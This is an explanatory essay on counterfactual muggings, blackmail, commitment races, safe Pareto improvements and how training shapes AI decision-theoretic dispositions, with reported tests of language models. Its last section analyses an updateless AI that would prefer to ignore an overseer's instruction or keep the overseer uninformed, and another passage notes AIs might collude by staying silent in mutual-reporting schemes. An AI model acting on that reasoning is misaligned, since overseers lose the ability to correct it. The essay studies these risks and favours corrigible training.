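An AI may often deal with people and other AIs that can predict it, at least roughly, even if it never meets anything like Omega. In his 2024 essay, Soto argued that situations equivalent to the counterfactual mugging are normal in such dealings. They arise whenever the AI would have to make itself worse off in a certain situation, and somebody else acts beforehand on a prediction of whether it would.

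Suppose an AI promises to pay a supplier after delivery. Once the supplier has delivered, the AI gains nothing more by paying, but a supplier that expects it to default won't deliver. In deterrence, retaliating doesn't undo any of the damage from an attack, but a rival that expects retaliation may not attack. In bargaining, an AI that turns down a poor offer may end up with nothing, but a buyer that foresees this may offer more. In all three cases, the AI's policy affects how often it has to pay, retaliate or turn down an offer. In a counterfactual mugging, by contrast, Omega asks for money half the time whatever the AI's policy is.

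### The mugger and the blackmailer

Like Omega, a blackmailer demands money from an AI whose response he can predict, but the best policy against blackmail is to refuse. In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail case, a researcher releases a virus only if he is almost certain that the AI will pay him $100 million to stop it. Unless stopped, the virus would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. The table gives the value of each response, assuming that the researcher and Omega predict perfectly.

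| When the AI's response is judged | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Omega, before the toss | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Omega, after tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Researcher, before he decides | −$100 million | $0 |
| Researcher, after he releases the virus | −$100 million | −$150 million |

The best policy, judged in advance, is to pay Omega and refuse the researcher. An AI that instead chooses after hearing each demand refuses Omega and pays the researcher, because those responses are better for it at that point.

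Committing to refuse before the threat saves the AI $100 million, because a researcher who foresees a refusal has no reason to release the virus. Once the virus is out, refusing loses the AI $50 million more than paying would. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even CDT recommends building an AI that refuses, although an AI that ran CDT would pay. If the researcher already had a copy of its code, a CDT agent would treat his prediction as fixed and might even give up $49 million to stop somebody from turning it into an agent that refuses.

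The case for refusing depends on how the researcher responds to his prediction. Suppose he always releases the virus against an AI that would pay, and does so with probability *e* against one that would refuse. Refusing then costs $150 million × *e* on average, so it is better than paying if *e* is below two thirds. If he releases the virus regardless, much as the crazy predictor always dares, paying is the better policy even when the AI chooses in advance.

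So the designer needs to know what the other agent would do if it expected a refusal. Omega would withhold the $10,000, and the researcher would withhold the virus.

Some demands involve neither a reward nor a threat, as in XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein's version replaces the termites with a corporate scandal, which has a probability of 0.4% and would cost the AI $150 million. The letter asks for $100 million and arrives only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the AI will pay. A policy of paying costs

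0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

on average, while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays anyway.

The researcher with the virus could also try to commit to a policy first, since he and the AI each do better by committing before the other. Suppose he commits to releasing the virus whatever he predicts, and the AI learns this before choosing its own policy. Then *e* is 1, and the AI should pay. If the AI had first committed to refusing and the researcher had learned of it, he would not have released the virus.

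### Racing to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when both sides see this advantage. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent threatens others if it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself.

The problem appears in an ordinary game of Chicken, where neither driver has special predictive powers. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Before they meet, either driver can throw its steering wheel out of the window, which commits it to daring. A driver that still has its wheel will swerve on seeing this, since 1 is better than −9. Suppose also that if both drivers keep their wheels, both will swerve. One driver's payoffs are then as follows.

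| | The other commits | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −9 | 5 |
| Wait | 1 | 3 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken with "commit" in place of "dare", so the drivers face the same problem at an earlier stage. If a driver assigns probability *q* to the other committing without looking, committing is worth 5 − 14*q* and waiting is worth 3 − 2*q*, so the driver should commit if *q* is below one sixth.

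If both drivers put *q* at 5%, each expects 4.3 from committing and 2.9 from waiting, so both commit and get −9. Accurate beliefs make crashes rarer but don't eliminate them. If each driver commits one time in six, and each knows this about the other, they crash on average once in 36 games.

Kokotajlo stresses that committing "first" mostly means committing before learning about the other agent's commitments, rather than committing earlier in time. Two agents could make incompatible commitments years apart if neither knew about the other at the time. Working out what another agent will probably do is also a way of learning about it, so an agent may be under pressure to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once.

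In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival standard of fairness. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands excessive, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI might not foresee this in time, because it has to commit early to get the benefit and so may commit before it is wise enough to choose well. People seldom end up in such fights, but he expects that AIs will be able to bind themselves, and prove that they have, more easily than people can. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but he recalls that when he first heard of updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

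An AI could try adding an exception to its commitment. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either AI can check what the other has done. Each could have included an exception, promising to back down if the demands clashed. But an AI that expects its rival to back down has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment without the exception.

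*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes provided that it commits before it simulates its rival. Both sides can then aim for roughly half of the pie and agree to punish excessive demands in proportion. If each claims 51%, for example, the proposed penalties leave each with 47%, slightly less than an even split.

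Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add a rule of yielding to any agent that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the rule. The rule seems to have no downside, since it can't encourage such demands from agents that don't know about it. But if agents adopt it, those that commit rashly without knowing about it win again. The author still thought the penalties might keep small clashes from escalating.

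### Does being updateless help?

An updateless AI doesn't need to bind itself to a commitment, because it already does what it would have committed to. Some people have hoped that sufficiently intelligent AIs will all be updateless and that this will settle their conflicts. Soto argued against this hope in a 2024 essay.

He starts from a trade-off in Chicken. If a driver's move depends on what the other does, the other can control it by committing to dare. A driver that dares regardless of what the other does can't be controlled this way, but it will crash into any other driver with the same policy. An updateless driver uses its prior to choose between these policies. If its prior gives a high enough probability that other drivers will yield, it will always dare, and two such drivers will crash. Demski has described the contest between updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed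 decision".

Updatelessness can therefore make matters worse. A driver that updates and hasn't bound itself will swerve when it sees that the other is committed. Soto compares the updateless driver to a gambler who stakes everything on the prior, with large gains if others yield and large losses otherwise. He leaves open which kind of agent would last longer, because agents that update may survive their conflicts but lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them.

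Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. He argued that such an agent should never need to stay ignorant, because learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted.

Soto agreed and said that his talk of fear had been a caricature. His concern is whether the agent should let its acts vary with what it learns. The answer depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

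The Chicken example supports Soto here. Suppose both drivers have time to read each other's code, and each learns that the other will dare. They have all the relevant information, but they still crash if each adopted a policy of daring no matter what it learns because its prior made the other seem likely to yield. Yudkowsky is right that information doesn't harm the agents, but it doesn't help them if their policies don't respond to it.

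Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to find a way to avoid such waste. Soto doubts that intelligence alone will be enough. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself. He thinks coordination may be more like playing against the copy, since smarter agents get better at cooperating but also at getting a little more for themselves.

One reader suggested that updateless agents could evaluate joint policies, which specify what every agent does, and choose among them by a shared rule for resolving conflicts. That would work if they had such a rule, but Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they don't, and Soto knows of no convincing argument that most very intelligent AIs would converge on one. Updating on computations but not observations would remove the reason to avoid thinking, but Soto doubts that every agent would adopt that compromise.

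### Making collisions less costly

Agents that can't agree on who should yield may still be able to agree to make a clash less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies such agreements. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement does so no matter how the parties would otherwise have played. For instance, two countries about to go to war over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

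In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on the Chicken payoffs above, in which the second driver can also concede, giving the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6, and the drivers could share the difference.

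So the drivers agree to play a token game, an idea from the same authors' earlier paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026). Each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their answers together. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that they really crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Otherwise, the second driver concedes and the first pays it 3, 4 or 5, depending on what they wrote. The table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

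| First driver, second driver | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers have no reason to play differently. Daring is still worthwhile only if the other driver dares with probability below one sixth. Two drivers that commit blindly will still collide, but each gets −2 instead of −9.

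A driver that expects its rival to yield expects to get 5, so it would reject a simpler agreement to toss a coin for who gets to dare, which would give each driver 3 on average. It has no such reason to reject the token game, which still gives it 5 if it is right about its rival.

In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, the drivers have no surplus to share, because every outcome except a crash already produces a total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers sell a security to an outsider in advance and split the proceeds. Under its terms, if both drivers write "dare", they avoid the crash but pay the holder 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. A buyer who thinks that each driver dares one time in six should pay up to 24/36, or two thirds, for the security. At that price, the drivers' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, and they never crash.

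Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such agreements are available by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements considerably more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But random payoffs may not resemble real conflicts. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a related problem, in which someone must choose a game for others to play without knowing which of several stable outcomes they would reach.

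For threats, the best-known safe improvement is a surrogate goal. The designer could make her AI care as much about the researcher burning $150 million of his own money as it does about the virus. He could then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to himself and with the same chance of success. If the AI refused and he carried out the threat, the designer would lose nothing. Unlike a policy of refusing every threat, a surrogate goal leaves the researcher no worse off, so he has no reason to resist it. But he has to be able to verify that the AI cares equally about both.

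Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to produce this behaviour in language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Models did much better when they detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one and then responded to the translation without seeing the original. Fine-tuning worked about as well, though they used GPT-3.5 for that, which is now several generations old.

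Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, because improvements differ in how much they favour each side. This brings back the bargaining problem in a milder form, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make it harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. If their usual strategies would clash, each program offers a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose one in both sets.

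DiGiovanni and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, every player is willing to offer enough to guarantee each player at least the worst payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In Chicken that payoff is 1, so a driver that stands firm does no worse than if it had yielded. The proof assumes the players choose their programs independently and don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In his research agenda, DiGiovanni adds that the published algorithm offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. He thinks making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but he hasn't confirmed it formally.

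Making clashes less harmful may also encourage bolder demands. A designer who knows that a clash will leave her AI with −2 instead of −9 may build a more aggressive AI, just as people with insurance may take less care. Other agents would then have reason to reject the agreement. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which an agent demands no more than it would have if the other side had declined to take part.

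An AI can also lose the option of using safe Pareto improvements by committing too early. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these improvements by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it can't reach anyone. Soto suggests that if a young AI seems about to make a naive commitment, its developers could first teach it about safe Pareto improvements, one of the few things he thinks seem safe for it to learn.

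## Can this disposition be trained into an AI, and do present systems have it?

Developers build present AI systems by training a neural network, adjusting its parameters until its outputs resemble good examples or earn high rewards. They don't code a decision theory by hand, so a designer who wants an AI that pays Omega has to ask what kind of training would reward paying.

### A mugging repeated over many episodes

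Suppose she builds a simulated mugging and runs her AI through it thousands of times. Each episode begins with a fair coin. On tails, the AI reads a message telling it that it has lost, and either pays $100 or refuses. On heads, the AI has nothing to decide. The simulated Omega shows the tails message to a copy of the AI, and adds $10,000 to the AI's score if the copy pays. If the AI pays with probability θ whenever it reads the tails message, its average score per episode is

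½ × (−$100 × θ) + ½ × ($10,000 × θ) = $4,950 × θ.

The designer could create many versions of the program, run each one through the simulation, and keep the version with the highest average. This favours paying, because each version's average includes what it earns on heads. Ten episodes are nearly always enough to separate a version that always pays from one that always refuses, because the payer finishes behind only if the coin lands tails all ten times, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

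Omega has to examine the version the designer is scoring. If it examined last week's version instead, every version being scored would earn the same on heads, and those that refuse to pay would come out $50 ahead on average.

### Learning the value of each act

Comparing whole programs takes a lot of computation, so many methods learn from individual acts. A value-based learner estimates the return from each act in each situation and learns to choose the act with the highest estimate. After the tails message, paying always brings −$100 and refusing always brings zero. The $10,000 arrives only in heads episodes, so it never enters either estimate. The learner and its copies therefore refuse, and its score on heads falls to zero.

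Joining the episodes into one long run wouldn't change this. The next toss doesn't depend on whether the AI has just paid or refused, so future rewards add the same amount to both estimates.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied value-based learners in environments where rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its acts. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every act it ever takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that if a learner settles on a policy, its value estimates become accurate, and it comes to choose by those estimates, then the policy must be strongly ratifiable.

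The paper doesn't discuss the mugging, but its theorem applies to it. Whatever θ is, paying after tails is worth $100 less than refusing, so refusing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, even though it is the worst one. In some other environments, the best policy is also ratifiable. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows your policy, for example, that policy is to mix the three moves evenly.

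A learner that stops trying alternatives could still end up paying by accident. If it initially estimated that refusing would cost $1,000, and never tried refusing, it would keep paying $100. A second theorem by Bell and colleagues allows for this, since it places no condition on acts the learner has stopped testing. But the learner would stop paying if it tried refusing a few times.

Learning to take one box in Newcomb's problem is easier than learning to pay Omega. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy. Taking one box is usually followed by $1,000,000, so a value-based learner learns to do it. The same learner wouldn't learn to pay Omega, even if Omega predicted perfectly, because paying and receiving the $10,000 never occur in the same episode. An AI that has learned to take one box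 may therefore still refuse to pay in the mugging.

Bell and colleagues also describe a realistic case of the difference between acts and policies. A manufacturer tests a self-driving car by having it drive cautiously on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others. Other drivers can't tell which day is which, so they treat the car the same way on both, and the drop in accidents seems well worth the extra travel time. Once cautious cars are common, drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial measured the effect of driving cautiously on a given day, but the manufacturer was choosing a policy that other drivers would learn about.

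A learner can avoid this mistake by assigning values to policies. One proposal is to train a network that takes a policy as input and predicts how well that policy will do. Bell and colleagues think this would work in principle but are unsure how practical it is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For simple Newcomb-like problems, it implements an agent that plans for the worst case among its hypotheses.

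### Credit for the decision inside the prediction

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the parameters to make an act more likely if a high reward followed it. Bell and colleagues left these methods to future work, but a short calculation shows their effect in the mugging.

The average score is $4,950 × θ, so raising θ raises it at a rate of $4,950. A standard policy-gradient learner estimates this rate from its own acts, multiplying each reward by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen act's probability changes with θ. For paying, that rate is 1/θ. On tails, the AI pays with probability θ and receives −$100, so paying contributes

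θ × (−$100) × 1/θ = −$100.

Refusing contributes nothing because its reward is zero. The AI makes no choice on heads, so the $10,000 doesn't reinforce any act. The reward credited to paying averages −$50 over both sides of the coin, so the learner drifts towards refusing.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats Omega's prediction as part of a fixed environment. Raising θ also makes the copy more likely to pay, which is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. The designer can restore this term by recording the copy's decision and treating it as the AI's own. This gives the correct estimate, −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950.

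| What the training compares | Push towards paying | The AI learns to |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of whole policies | +$4,950 | Pay |
| Values of acts after tails | −$100 | Refuse |
| Policy gradient, AI's own acts only | −$50 | Refuse |
| Policy gradient, copy's acts included | +$4,950 | Pay |

If training credits the copy's decisions, the AI may learn to pay for the wrong reason. The copy reads "tails" when the coin has landed heads, and in training about half of all tails messages go to copies. The AI could learn that paying after such a message brings $10,000 about half the time, which is how an agent would reason if it suspected it was a simulation. If it later met Omega and had clear evidence that it was not a copy, it might refuse to pay. The designer would have to test the trained AI in cases where it can tell whether it is a copy.

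She could also train the AI without rewards, by having it imitate examples of agents that pay. Imitation avoids the problem of credit, but it has the same weakness as a list. The AI might pay in every case that resembles an example and still show its low cards in Alice's game.

### What the grader knows

Many rewards come from a grader, a person or another program that scores what the AI did. Oesterheld (2019) asked in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* whether the AI's decision theory or the grader's governs such a system. He assumed that the AI chooses whatever it expects to score best, and that the grader's score is an estimate of how much value the AI achieved.

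The answer depends on what the grader looks at when scoring the AI. Suppose the AI faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the grader sees how much money the AI ends up with, the grader learns nothing more from the AI's choice, and the score depends only on the money. An AI that reasons causally then takes both boxes, and one that reasons evidentially takes one, whatever the grader thinks of decision theory.

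But suppose the money goes into an investment the grader can't see, so the grader has to estimate the amount from the AI's choice. An evidential grader scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. A causal grader always scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one. Either kind of AI will now do what the grader's theory recommends. Oesterheld concludes that a designer who wants the AI to follow the grader's theory should have the grader score the choice before it observes anything new about the world, though the scores will be less accurate and the AI may learn more slowly.

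That precaution isn't enough in the mugging. Omega asks for money only on tails, so a grader who sees that the AI paid can infer that the coin landed tails without seeing the coin or the AI's balance. Causal and evidential graders would then both score the payment at −$100. Oesterheld mentions that choosing a policy in advance can differ from choosing an act, but doesn't pursue the issue in his paper.

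The grader could reward paying by scoring the policy "pay if asked" at $4,950 before the toss, or by giving the act of paying that same score after the AI has paid. Even a value-based learner would then pay, because paying after tails would earn it a score of $4,950 instead of −$100.

Scoring acts in this way is hard because, for each request, the grader has to work out what the odds were beforehand and what the other party would have done if it had expected a refusal. A grader who reads that the AI gave a stranger $100 and got nothing back may mark it down. But if graders give full marks whenever the stranger mentions a coin flip, they will train the AI to pay swindlers.

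### Training a model against its copies

One experiment shows that rewards for individual acts can change a language model's views on decision theory, though it doesn't use counterfactual muggings. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 research note, describes training Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. In most of the games, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

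The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the game and had the model answer each one 16 times at every step of training. They graded each answer by its average score against the other 15, then reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, so training favours defection. Yet a model that always cooperates scores 1 against its copy, compared with 0 for one that always defects. The same method would favour refusal in the mugging, because among answers to the tails message, those that pay would score −$100 and those that refuse would score zero.

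After 70 training steps, the experimenters asked the model which decision theory is correct. Over 1,000 samples, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also asked it 130 questions about its attitudes, whose answers could agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. Its answers to 24 questions changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and its answers to 2 changed the other way.

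The shift is hard to interpret as a loss of good judgement, because an EDT agent that knew exactly how often it cooperates would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, so it would defect too. One reader who favours FDT thought FDT should probably also recommend defection here. The experimenters stress that they made the setting very simple so that observing the effect would take few resources. They have no good estimate of its size in commercial training, and they think developers might easily reverse it by training for the attitudes they want.

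Even so, a designer can't assume that a disposition to pay will survive later training. If she instils it by comparing whole policies, and another team then rewards the AI for its profit on each transaction, the second round may remove it. The Kimi result suggests this could happen even if no transaction resembles a mugging.

Developers may not always want to prevent such a shift. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* suggests that following CDT might make some ways of seizing power harder for badly misaligned AIs, but may also make conflicts between AIs more likely. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* warns that safety plans that rely on several AIs to report one another could fail, because AIs that cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas might all keep quiet.

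### What language models say they would do

Researchers have tested language models mainly on Newcomb's problem and its relatives. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of such questions. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, their main finding was that models with greater general ability, and models that reasoned better about decision theory, were more likely to take one box.

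The dataset is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands decision theory, for instance by asking what a given theory recommends. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 are the attitude questions that the Kimi experimenters used, which have no correct answers.

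*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also reports an informal test from early 2026. All seven models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max) said they would take one box. The tester then cut the possible $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both about $1,010, so even EDT recommends taking both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok worked out roughly the same averages as DeepSeek but still took one box.

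The tester also tried a problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is the right choice under CDT and FDT, but not under a simple version of EDT, because it is evidence of the gene. Qwen declined to answer, and the other six models said they would smoke. The combination of taking one box and smoking fits FDT better than CDT or EDT. But the tester asked each model only a few times, found that the models' stated confidence changed with the wording, and suggested that they may be repeating what people write about these problems online.

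More recent models state a clearer preference. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct, both chose FDT every time. An agent that follows FDT would pay Omega, but endorsing a theory is weak evidence of what a model will do. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which reports an informal test from 2025, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons. In its pilot results, models were less willing to cooperate with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma than to take one box, although the two problems have a similar structure.

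A model's answers can also conflict with each other. After its training, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a twin is irrational. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, whose users typically favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, Kimi answered no in all 20 samples.

None of these results is about the counterfactual mugging, and there seems to be no published test of recent models on it. Results on Newcomb's problem don't show whether a model would pay in a mugging, because an EDT agent takes one box but refuses to pay Omega. DTBench's scoring of attitudes isn't designed to show this either. In a mugging, it would count refusing as agreeing with both EDT and CDT, and paying as agreeing with neither.

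A useful test would give the model something to lose, such as part of a budget it needs for a task, and would reward it on heads according to how copies of it respond to the tails message. The testers could first ask the model what it would do, then compare its answer with what it does. They could also vary the odds, since a model that follows the best policy should pay when the probability of tails is 0.98 and refuse when it is 0.995, while one that has learned that paying is the approved answer would probably pay both times. Adding the researcher's blackmail would show whether the model can distinguish a mugging from a threat.

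### Keeping a commitment and accepting correction

An AI that keeps its commitments after learning that it has lost may also keep them after its overseers tell it to stop. Suppose an overseer learns that the coin landed tails and tells the AI to keep its $100. For an updateless AI, this instruction is one more observation, and it responds in whatever way looked best under its prior. Omega can predict the overseer as well as the AI. If the overseer will intervene with probability *k*, and the AI will obey, the AI's disposition to pay is worth

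$4,950 × (1 − *k*).

If *k* is one tenth, obeying costs the AI $495 on average. Judged by its prior, the AI would do better to ignore the instruction or to keep the overseer from learning that it had lost.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, as a kind of trust. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. A corrigible AI trusts humans in this sense. When somebody comes to change it or shut it down, it does not want to prevent this, encourage it or manipulate the person. The AI in the example lacks this trust, because it would prefer an overseer who never intervened.

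Their tiling theorems don't show how to build an AI that passes. The theorems concern an AI's trust in its own later choices, and the AI judges those choices by a single prior and a single set of values. The model contains no humans, whereas an overseer may have different beliefs and values, and she gives her instruction after the toss. A proof that an AI has no reason to rewrite itself also doesn't show whether it would let anyone else rewrite it. The three authors present corrigibility as one of the applications they hope for, and say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they offer significant practical advice.

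An updateless AI can still follow instructions. If, under its prior, overseers step in only when they have spotted a swindler, obeying them saves $100 each time and costs nothing with an honest Omega. But the AI obeys because it trusts the overseer under its prior, and the prior may be what needs correcting. The AI that gave half its prior to Lizard World refuses to pay Omega even after learning that it is on Earth. If the lizards would also withhold their reward from an AI that paid on its designer's orders, it would disregard an order to pay for the same reason that it disregards its evidence.

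The designer could instead train the AI to keep its commitments when it gets evidence about the coin, but to give them up when an authorised person tells it to. At the standard stakes, this reduces the AI's expected winnings only slightly if overseers rarely intervene. Even if they intervene one time in ten, the disposition is still worth $4,455. The training would have to reward the AI for accepting the instruction, and for leaving the overseer free to give it, even though both lower its expected winnings.

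Other agents would then have a reason to study the overseers. An AI that refuses all blackmail gives the researcher no reason to release his virus, but he has one again if he expects a frightened overseer to order the AI to pay once the virus is out. To deter him, the overseers would have to refuse as predictably as the AI does.
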